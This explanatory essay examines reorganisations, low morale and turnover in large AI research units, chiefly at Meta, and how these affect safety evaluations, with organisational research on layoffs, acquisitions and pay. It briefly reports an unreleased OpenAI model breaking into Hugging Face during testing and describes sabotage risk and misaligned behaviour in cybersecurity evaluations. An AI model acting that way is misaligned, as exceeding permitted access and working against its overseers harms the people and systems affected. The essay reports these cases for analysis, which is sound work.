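# Internal dysfunction and low morale in large AI research units: causes, effects on safety work, and leaks

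## How large AI units work and where safety staff fit in

An AI unit is a division of a company that builds, studies or tests AI models. It can have a few dozen people or several thousand. The unit is most of the company at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but it is part of a much larger business at Google and Meta. Since 2023 large companies, including Meta, have repeatedly reorganised these units, and staff have described low morale, unclear priorities and colleagues leaving. These problems matter beyond employees and shareholders because the same units also check whether their models are dangerous. The first people to test whether a new model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

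### The groups and what they need from each other

Companies organize their AI units differently, but most large units contain five kinds of group. Long-term researchers try ideas that may take years to produce results, or never produce any. Training teams run the huge computing jobs that turn data into a model. The model first learns to predict text and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Product teams turn the result into a chatbot, a coding tool or a service for other businesses. Infrastructure teams keep the chips running and schedule the jobs on them. Safety teams work mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. Much of their work consists of evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Managers often use the results to decide whether to release the model.

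Each of these groups depends on the others to finish its work. Training teams need ideas from the researchers and a steady supply of chips. Product teams need a model by a date they can promise to customers. Safety staff need a version close to the one customers will get, because later training can add abilities that an earlier draft lacked. They also need chips to run their tests on, engineers to build safeguards, and a manager who will act on a bad result. The rest of the unit needs evidence from the safety staff before it can ship the model. Some of that evidence now also bears on legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with a Californian law on frontier AI and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

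These needs compete for chips and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. The system reads a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Anthropic also admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its safety goals call for sacrifices from several parts of the business and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

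A safety team can be embedded in the group that builds the model, or it can be separate and report to someone outside that group. Embedded staff tend to hear of problems early, but their manager may also be responsible for meeting the deadline. Separate staff can object more freely but may learn of problems later. Many companies have both kinds of team.

### One model's path from training to release

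Anthropic's policy, a voluntary framework that covers only catastrophic risks, is a useful example because it specifies who does what. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page.

Anthropic's testing starts from questions fixed in advance. One is whether the model could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another is whether it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. A third is whether it could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The policy also covers the risk of sabotage, in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems could work against the people relying on it. In-house subject-matter experts carry out the risk assessments,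 drawing on tests by Anthropic's staff and, where appropriate, by outsiders.

Safety work has to begin well before launch. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment (when employees start using the model in their own work) and external deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

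The process at Anthropic produces system cards for individual models and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all publicly released models and some that only employees use. If a model released between Risk Reports is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic promises a separate analysis of its risks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an outside research group, were consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. But it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

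At Anthropic, the experts who assess the risks also draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

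Outside reviewers can embarrass Anthropic, but they have no veto. The company commits to using them only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

Anthropic has also changed its commitments on pausing. Under the first version of the policy, in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It no longer commits to meeting its strictest recommendations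 if other developers don't, but it can still choose to pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though people at the company judge what is acceptable.

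An evaluation can still slow a company down. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the company requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. By 1 September further tests had confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the first model to do so.

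At both companies, safety staff provide evidence and advice, and executives decide. Much of their influence comes from doing good tests in time to inform those decisions and from having someone senior who listens. Safety staff can easily lose both when a unit is reorganized.

### The steps that rest on a few people

Companies rarely publish how many people work on each step, but some steps clearly require rare skills. A person who writes a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons has to know both biology and how language models fail. Another scarce skill is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which can make the model seem safer than it is.

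When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, for example, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or sampling many answers and keeping the best. The company judged the danger small. One round of tests had also finished three days late, so Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing testers. OpenAI guards against underestimating a model's ability by treating any single measurement as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model.

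Testers' judgement matters more as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research had become harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Experienced testers bring a good deal of tacit knowledge (know-how they have not written down) to such assessments, and the unit loses it when they leave.

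Outside testers can do some of the checking. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. AI models also do some of it. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Both arrangements still require employees who know how the company trained the model and can tell an outsider where to look.

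### Morale, turnover and ways of speaking up

A reorganisation is a change in who reports to whom, which teams exist or what they work on, with or without layoffs. Morale is how willing people in a group are to do their work and how confident they are in it and in their leaders. Researchers measure morale with surveys or infer it from behaviour. The two methods can give different results, since someone may complain in a survey but still work late.

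Turnover is the share of staff who leave in a given period. If 30 people leave over a year from a unit that averages 200, annual turnover is 15%. Turnover is voluntary when people quit and involuntary when the company dismisses them. The unit-wide rate can hide the departures that matter most for safety. If two of five biology testers quit a unit of 1,000 people, they add only 0.2 percentage points to the unit's turnover, but the testing group loses 40% of its members.

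Employees who see a problem can stay silent, leave, or raise it with someone who could act on it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously and choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. Staff may still distrust such a channel and keep quiet if they have watched a colleague suffer for speaking up. Researchers call this fall in willingness to report a chilling effect.

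A leak is an unauthorised release of internal information, usually to a journalist and usually anonymous. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, a regulator or the public, and the law may protect it. An employee who sends a reporter next year's product plans is only leaking, but sending proof that managers hid a failed safety test may also be whistleblowing.

Dysfunction means that work fails because of how people are organised. For example, two teams each assume that the other has run a test, so nobody runs it, or a safety team finds a fault and no manager has the authority to order the repair. Ordinary disagreement is different. If a tester and a product manager argue for a week over whether a model is ready, and someone then hears both and decides, the organisation has worked, even if one of them is angry about the decision. A decision can also be right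 but widely disliked. Researchers may resent losing a fifth of their chips to monitoring, even if the monitoring catches something. All three situations can produce complaints, so telling them apart requires looking at what happened to the work.

### A chain of causes, and other ways to explain it

The worry about large AI units is that a reorganisation lowers morale, people leave, safety work gets weaker, and eventually someone tells the outside world. This sequence is plausible, but evidence for one of its four links does little to support the others. If each link held independently in 70% of cases (an invented figure), the whole sequence would follow about 24% of reorganisations.

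Showing that a reorganisation damaged morale requires measurements from before and after it, preferably alongside a similar unit that managers left alone. A count of departures is not enough to show that low morale made people leave, because AI researchers also leave for better pay or to start companies. Effects on safety work are probably the hardest to establish from outside, since this requires evidence of tests that staff skipped, shortened or finished after the release. Outsiders also see only the cases in which someone talked, so a company with silent staff can look healthier than one whose staff complain.

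Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how easy it is to blame a safety failure on staffing changes because of timing alone. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model lacked monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. Staffing might have contributed to that misjudgment, but the closeness of the two events in time is no evidence that it did.

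Organisational problems can affect safety work without lowering morale. For example, a reorganisation can leave no one responsible for a test. Effects can also run in the other direction, since a leak can lower morale and a safety failure can lead managers to reorganise.

A disappointing model release may cause both low morale and a reorganisation. It could discourage staff and put executives under pressure to respond by rearranging the teams. Anyone who surveyed the unit a month after the reorganisation might blame it for the low morale, even though morale had already fallen and the reorganisation might have helped. Only a measurement of morale from before the announcement could show this, and companies seldom publish those.

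## How repeated reorganisation lowered morale in Meta's AI units

Meta is probably the best-documented case of a company repeatedly reorganising its AI units. Most of the evidence comes from memos, recordings and interviews, which show why people were unhappy more clearly than how many were. But it includes a detailed description of morale from July 2025, before most of the changes took effect.

### Three structures in three months

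On 27 May 2025 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, announced that the company would divide its AI staff into two teams to get new features to users faster (Axios, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025). Connor Hayes would lead one team, which would build products such as the Meta AI assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would lead the other, AGI Foundations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person.)

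This arrangement lasted about a month. Llama 4, the latest in Meta's main family of models, had disappointed people outside the company, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had begun to doubt that the existing teams would catch up with rivals. In June he agreed to pay roughly $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a start-up that prepares data for training models. Its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta to lead a new team of highly paid researchers, according to Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*. By the end of the month Zuckerberg had put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, wrote that he was betting on money, talent and computing power to beat rivals.

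In August, Wang reorganised the staff again, folding all of Meta's AI work into the new organisation and dividing it into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). All four leaders reported to him, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief scientist. In an email that Business Insider published, Wang acknowledged that reorganisations can be disruptive but argued that this one would let Meta reach superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) sooner.

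Meta's AI staff had worked under three structures in less than three months. Such frequent changes can lower morale even if each one makes sense, because people have to prove themselves to a new manager and may have to drop a project before it produces anything.

Wang's own research group, TBD Lab, also worked apart from everyone else. The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* described about 100 handpicked researchers working in a secure part of Meta's headquarters that requires a special badge. Wang and Zuckerberg both have offices there, and colleagues from other teams have occasionally tried to sneak in. Some recruits reportedly received pay packages worth more than $100 million, usually spread over several years. The group had higher pay and status than most of the people who had been building Meta's models.

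### What was already wrong

Tijmen Blankevoort, a scientist who worked on Llama, posted a 2,000-word essay on Meta's internal message board as he was leaving the company. The Information's Kalley Huang reported on it in July 2025. "I have yet to meet someone in Meta-GenAI that truly enjoys being there," Blankevoort wrote of the generative AI group, which had nearly 2,000 people, according to *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025). He said most of them weren't clear what their mission was. He described a "culture of fear", which he blamed on constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs, and compared the dysfunction to a cancer spreading through the company, as NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025) reported.

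Blankevoort can't have met everyone in a group that size, and people who quit are often unhappier than those who stay. But he signed the essay and posted it where colleagues could dispute it, and other members of the team had complained in the preceding months of infighting, burnout and a lack of focus. The essay appeared only about a month after Meta began its overhaul, so it mostly describes problems that Wang inherited.

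Saxe (2026), a second named insider, describes the fear more fully in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*. He recalled that the company measured everyone's work and used the results to decide on promotions, bonuses and dismissals, and he estimated that it pushed out about 20% of staff in a year. Saxe always received a high rating, but he had a bad spell of about two months. He had started a project that used language models to moderate content, and when it grew he handed his share to more established colleagues, which left him with nothing to be judged on. His manager began to hint that he would lose his job, and Saxe cried in a Saturday meeting.

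A reorganisation might be more frightening at Meta than at a company with gentler reviews, because anyone whose project disappears could end up in Saxe's position, with a review coming and no results to show. Saxe also said that when Zuckerberg announced a new priority, ambitious people rushed into the new teams, whether or not they believed in the idea, and competed for the most glamorous parts of the work. He said the resulting products were often muddled.

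But Saxe also "loved" his time there. He got involved in Llama by reading the team's internal posts and messaging its members, and found colleagues who would argue about ideas from first principles. He left in February 2026, just after a promotion, to start a company. His account suggests that low morale and good work can coexist.

### Cuts that spared the newcomers

On 22 October 2025 Wang told staff that Meta would cut roughly 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, about a fifth of its positions. The division had nearly 3,000 employees, according to Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that the cuts affected product teams, infrastructure and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab. TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) noted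 that many of the highly paid recruits worked there.

Wang argued that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would have more responsibility. He praised the employees whose jobs were cut and expected most of them to find other jobs at Meta. They lost access to internal systems immediately and had a termination date of 21 November, according to R&D World. Their severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

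Some insiders agreed with Wang's diagnosis. People familiar with the unit told CNBC that colleagues considered it "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing power. A smaller unit might well have worked better, but the way Meta chose the cuts could have led established staff to think that their years at the company mattered less than belonging to the new lab.

Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left at the end of 2025 to launch a start-up. He had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, but the reorganisation had him reporting to Wang, who is more than 35 years younger. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reported that he told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had "no experience with research" and was on a quest that led to "a dead end". These remarks don't establish whether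 he left because of Wang's inexperience or the direction of the work, or for some other reason. His disagreement with the direction could have given him a reason to start a company whoever was in charge.

### Conscripts in Applied AI

The changes in 2026 were much larger. In March Meta set up Applied AI to support Superintelligence Labs, and the unit grew to about 6,500 engineers and product managers. In April Meta announced plans to lay off 10% of its workforce, or about 8,000 people, and carried out the cuts in May. It moved another 7,000 people into new AI work, many of them into Applied AI.

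Many employees learned of their transfer from a sudden email. They said they could join the unit or leave the company, according to iFeng's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by Wired and Business Insider. Some began calling themselves draftees. Their job was to write puzzles, tests and coding exercises for training AI models. Tangermann's *Meta’s Super Expensive New AI Team Is Already a Complete Catastrophe* relayed complaints from three employees who had spoken to Wired anonymously. One called the unit "literally the gulag" and described having no purpose, hardly any contact with colleagues and new tasks every week.

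Meta gave this work to expensive engineers partly because its models were still worse than people at technical jobs such as coding. According to an internal notice, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) needed real examples of how people use computers. In a leaked recording of a May meeting, Zuckerberg said that Meta's employees were on average much more capable than the contractors who usually prepare such data. He may have been right, but it meant that employees were given dull work because of their skill at more interesting work.

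The unit's structure probably lowered morale further, because some managers had up to 50 direct reports. Meeting each of 50 people for half an hour a week would take a manager 25 hours, compared with ten hours for a group of 20. An engineer with a bad assignment had little chance of getting much of a manager's attention, let alone a different assignment.

In the second week of June, an employee broke into a livestreamed presentation and demanded that the hosts insult a senior AI executive on the employee's behalf. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reported that the call was open to thousands of staff and that Wired had heard a recording. The outburst came from one person, so executives' own statements are better evidence that the discontent was widespread. The same week, Cox told Instagram's staff that the past several months had been "difficult" and "brutal",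 according to Mediaite's *Meta Employee Hijacks Livestreamed Meeting and Rants About Top Exec*.

Andrew Bosworth, the Meta chief technology officer who oversaw Applied AI, then admitted in a memo that the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the changes. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* pointed out that Meta regretted how it had explained the reorganisation but largely stood by the reorganisation itself. Meta planned to limit managers to about 20 direct reports and let Applied AI engineers apply for other jobs at the company. It also promised bigger travel and event budgets and better office kitchens.

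Zuckerberg said something similar in a memo on 12 June, which Reuters obtained. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*. He repeated that Meta expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and promised to look for new roles for people it had reassigned to train models. He defended the transfers by arguing that creating the new jobs had allowed Meta to shrink other teams, because it could move people back if it had cut too deeply.

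### The software that watched staff work

In April Meta had also begun recording the clicks, keystrokes and browsing of its US staff to train AI agents, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Zuckerberg told employees that models learn "by watching really smart people do things".

Staff had reason to wonder what would happen to their jobs once the models had learned from the recordings. Bosworth, who leads a group that aims to change Meta's own work through AI agents, had written in April that the company was building towards a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The recordings therefore combined surveillance with a threat to people's jobs, and they also affected staff whom Meta had neither dismissed nor transferred.

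More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against the programme by 20 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The number later passed 1,600, about 2% of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs. Others may have opposed the programme but been afraid to sign while Meta was cutting jobs. Because people across the company signed the petition, it is weaker evidence about the AI units than about Meta as a whole.

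In early June, Meta responded to the protests by agreeing to roll back parts of the programme. On 22 June it suspended the whole programme while it investigated how private conversations and performance data had accidentally become accessible to all staff. Meta said that it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. On an internal forum, one employee summed up the mood with a joke sign that read "0 days since our last nonsense".

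In August, news emerged that Meta had reportedly considered a still larger restructuring, built around AI, that would have laid off thousands more people, but abandoned it because the AI was not good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta Reportedly Abandoned An AI-Focused Restructuring Plan*). If this is right, employees who feared that Meta wanted to replace them with software had reason to, although the software was further from being able to do their jobs than they might have supposed.

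### Five causes of low morale

Several things happened to Meta's staff at once, and no one has measured how much each contributed to low morale. But the evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

Loss of choice over work is the best-supported explanation for low morale, at least in Applied AI. Employees complained directly about the compulsory transfers, and Meta responded by letting them apply for other jobs. But the effects of compulsion and tedium are hard to separate, because engineers who had volunteered to write puzzles all week might have come to hate it too.

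There is also good evidence that priorities kept shifting. In accounts given under their own names, Blankevoort and Saxe independently described AI staff who lacked a shared purpose. According to people who described leadership discussions to the Financial Times, Wang wanted to concentrate on better models while some other executives wanted to release products quickly. Emily Dalton Smith, whom Meta had chosen in April to lead product work on its internal AI tools, announced in June that she was leaving, as The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) reported. Her reasons aren't known, but her team had to adjust to another change of leader after two months.

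There is good evidence that a smaller group resented the new leaders. LeCun criticised Wang on the record. People who had worked on Llama complained more specifically about credit. Muse Spark, the first major model from TBD Lab, used some of Llama 4's code and data, according to people familiar with the project, yet Wang suggested that his team had built it "from scratch". This irritated people who felt he had ignored the Llama team's work. They could object to this even if they accepted a boss who was younger or came from outside research.

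Unequal pay has the weakest support of the five explanations. The staff whose complaints became public talked mainly about fear, pointless tasks, surveillance and a lack of direction, although the huge pay packages were widely covered and a Llama engineer would naturally resent them. Saxe praised the company for feeling egalitarian despite enormous differences in wealth. The people with the largest packages also had the most protection from layoffs and the closest access to Zuckerberg, so any resentment of them could have been about status or security as much as money.

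Fear of layoffs spread well beyond the AI units. In May, thirteen current and former employees described anger and anxiety over Meta's embrace of AI to The New York Times, and on the eve of the cuts hundreds of staff in New York planned to meet for drinks to "commiserate or celebrate". Blankevoort had named layoffs as a cause of fear ten months earlier. But fear of layoffs can't fully explain the low morale. Zuckerberg said in May that there would be no more mass layoffs that year, and the revolt in Applied AI still came to a head in June. Some staff may not have believed him, but people in the unit were also complaining about the work itself.

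Observers disagree about when the decline began. Orosz (2026) argued in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that Meta had a strong engineering culture until about April 2026 and that its leaders wrecked it within weeks. Blankevoort thought that the AI group was already in serious trouble in mid-2025. Both could be right, since Orosz was writing about engineers across the company, many of whom had little to do with Llama. The compulsory transfers and the tracking software may have been the first serious blow to those engineers, whereas the reorganisations seem to have worsened an existing problem in the AI group.

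### Better models from an unhappy company

Meta defends the changes by saying that its old AI organisation was failing. Thousands of people at the company worked on AI, but its models were still falling behind. Wang has argued that a very small team of exceptional people will always move faster than a large organisation that spreads responsibility. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman in August 2025 that the constant upheaval didn't worry him, because companies in such a fast-moving field have to change course.

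Meta also had a financial reason for the layoffs. They helped to pay for its planned spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025 and mostly on AI infrastructure. Meta made more than $26 billion in profit in the first three months of the year, but it still had to choose between spending on chips and spending on salaries.

Results improved in April 2026, when TBD Lab released Muse Spark, which the Financial Times judged Meta's most credible model yet. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of work the lab had done in a short time "very impressive". But a former employee said that Meta's leaders had set a low bar for the model while other companies were moving fast. Wang acknowledged that it trailed rivals at coding, and several employees said that colleagues who tested it for software development still preferred Anthropic's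 Claude. Meta was also slow to give outside developers access. In September it released a family of open-source models and an AI assistant, also under the Muse name.

Models can improve while morale falls, especially when different people are involved. About 100 researchers in TBD Lab led the work on Muse Spark, while much of the open anger came from a unit of about 6,500 people. The lab also released the model before most of the 2026 transfers, so its success isn't evidence that the transfers worked. The later September models may have benefited from the exercises that Applied AI's engineers wrote, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

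Meta continued to attract senior researchers during the turmoil of 2025. It recruited Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By October it had also hired Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta's reputation had evidently not deterred everyone, though its very high pay may have outweighed some recruits' doubts.

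Meta found it harder to keep these researchers than to hire them. Pang went to OpenAI after seven months. Tulloch, whose pay had made him famous in the industry, was leaving by 9 September 2026, the day after Meta announced the new Muse models. Citing a person briefed on the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until after a successful launch. His reasons are unclear. Layoffs or compulsory transfers probably did not drive him out, because he worked in the lab that the reorganisations had favoured. He is also unlikely to have left in sudden anger, since he was willing to wait for the launch.

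## What research shows about layoffs, mergers, pay gaps and quitting

Tulloch's departure is hard to interpret partly because so much had changed at Meta by then, including the leaders, the pay and the work. Researchers who study other workplaces can often separate such causes by comparing large numbers of people who did and didn't go through a layoff or takeover. They have studied groups such as university staff, share analysts and Indian rope-makers, but few if any AI researchers.

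### Why people quit after a layoff

Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, used data on some 200 companies in several industries to test whether companies that lay off some of their staff keep the rest. Companies that laid off just 0.5% of their workforce had average turnover of 13%, compared with 10.4% at companies with no layoffs, according to a press release quoted in Managerial Econ's *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008). In a company of 1,000 people, this would mean five layoffs and about 26 extra departures.

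Retellings of the study differ. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After Layoffs, There’s Survivor’s Guilt* attributes the 13% to companies with "big staff cuts", which would make it much less surprising. Another popular version, in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company*, is that cutting 1% of staff raises voluntary turnover by 31%. This is a relative increase, so turnover of 10.4% would rise to about 13.6%, not to 41%. If this figure and the press release are both right, doubling the cut from 0.5% to 1% adds only 0.6 percentage points to turnover, and the first few layoffs cause most of the increase. That would make sense if people react mainly to learning that their employer is willing to lay people off.

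Trevor and Nyberg argue that layoffs lead more people to quit by weakening their commitment to the company. The effect was smaller at companies whose procedures conveyed fairness or whose practices tied people to the organisation. It was larger at companies that did more to develop careers, presumably because their staff could more easily find other jobs. So both broken expectations and outside offers seem to matter. But companies that cut jobs are often already in trouble, so some people may have quit because the business was failing rather than because of the layoffs.

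Evidence on timing partly answers this objection. HealthLeaders reported that Sima Sajjadiani of the University of British Columbia and two colleagues studied about 1 million employees of one large retailer and found that layoff announcements had a strong and immediate effect on quitting among employees who kept their jobs. A slow decline in the business would be less likely to produce such a sudden change. The study also found that when the retailer laid off high performers, both good and poor performers began to leave.

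A layoff can also make people more likely to quit later jobs at other employers. Trevor and other researchers found that after a first layoff, people were 56% more likely to quit any later job than they had been before it, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. For the job immediately after the layoff, the figure was 65%. An AI company that hires people laid off by a rival may therefore find them more likely to leave, even if it has done nothing wrong.

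### Fewer new ideas

Besides losing people, a research unit can suffer if those who stay become less inventive. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, studied this at an electronics company with more than 30,000 employees. They had already surveyed staff in January 1993, about four months before the chairman announced that the company would cut 12–15% of its workforce. They then surveyed new random samples twice during the cuts and once about five months after they ended. In total, 754 people responded.

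Before the cuts, staff rated the creativity of their workplace at an average of 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 4. In July 1994, when the cuts were a little over half done, the average was 2.35. That drop of more than half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary) is substantial for a survey of this kind. By May 1995 the creativity rating had regained only half of the loss, while the productivity rating had almost returned to its old level.

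The company's records also support this. Employees submit invention disclosures when they think they have invented something, often long before anyone applies for a patent. Disclosures fell by 24% between the year the cuts began and the year they ended, while the number of employees fell by 15%, so disclosures per employee fell by about 11%. Patent applications fell only in line with staff numbers, but they take so long to prepare that many probably described earlier work.

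Expecting cuts seems to have been worse for employees than having been through them. People who expected their department to shrink in the coming year reported lower morale and job satisfaction, and said they were more likely to leave for another company or industry. Past cuts in a person's own department had weaker links with morale and no significant link with plans to leave. Amabile and Conti advised companies to finish layoffs quickly and then promise a period without any. Zuckerberg made a similar promise to Meta's staff in May 2026.

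These correlations were modest. Past cuts, expected cuts and the stability of people's work groups together explained only about 4% of the differences in how creative people thought their workplace was. The study covered a single company, whose main market was changing radically then. Only 29–46% of the people approached in each round replied, and those who replied in 1995 had survived the layoffs, so they might have differed from the original staff.

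*Workplace pressure moderates perception of threat or opportunity and employee creativity*, a survey of 348 people in high-tech companies, found that those who saw downsizing as an opportunity felt more creative afterwards than those who saw it as a threat. This may reflect people's temperament as much as the effect of the layoffs, since optimists might rate both the cuts and their own creativity more highly.

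Studies disagree more sharply about productivity. Both productivity and creativity fell during the cuts that Amabile and Conti studied, but Personnel Today reported on research in which job insecurity raised productivity while reducing creativity. The researchers ran an experiment with 104 students and surveyed 144 staff in five organisations. They suggested that people might work harder because they expected closer scrutiny, and that the improvement would probably fade. An AI unit under threat of layoffs could keep releasing models on schedule while producing fewer of the ideas it will need two years later, and its managers would have little reason to notice the decline.

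### Being transferred without a choice

Meta's engineers complained about forced transfers to Applied AI. The closest large-scale evidence on moves like these comes from company takeovers, where most employees of the acquired company have no say in who their new employer will be.

In *Predictable Exodus* (2019), the economist J. Daniel Kim used US Census data to study about 3,700 acquisitions of young high-tech companies between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 acquired workers with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching them by age, gender and earnings. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed in later years, probably because the people who disliked their new employer had already left.

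Kim argued that many people who choose a start-up are a poor match for a large company. He gives the example of Dialpad, an internet-calling start-up with about 40 employees that Yahoo bought in 2005. More than 70% left within three years, and those who left were frustrated with Yahoo's bureaucracy. In a wider test, Kim found that acquired workers were more likely to leave the buyer if colleagues who had left before the takeover had tended to join other start-ups. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) found that coming from a more entrepreneurial employer predicted departures among acquired workers but not among ordinary hires, who presumably knew what to expect. This supports the view that acquired workers leave partly because they didn't choose their new employer, and not just because its culture is unfamiliar.

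Better outside offers probably matter too. Acquired workers in the top quarter of earners were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on. Kim suggested that they might have been waiting to collect shares the buyer had promised them. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found a similar pattern using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. The gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary staff was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, who make up much of an AI lab's staff.

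The Census records don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer dismissed. Kim excluded the roughly 10% who never really joined the buyer, and found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. This makes mass dismissals a less likely explanation for the departures but doesn't rule them out, since software engineers often find new jobs quickly.

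### Colleagues' pay

In 2008, the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment using the site at three University of California campuses. The researchers emailed randomly chosen staff to ask whether they knew about the site, then surveyed all staff a few days later. About half of those emailed used the site, compared with 19% of the others. Most of the new visitors looked up colleagues in their own department.

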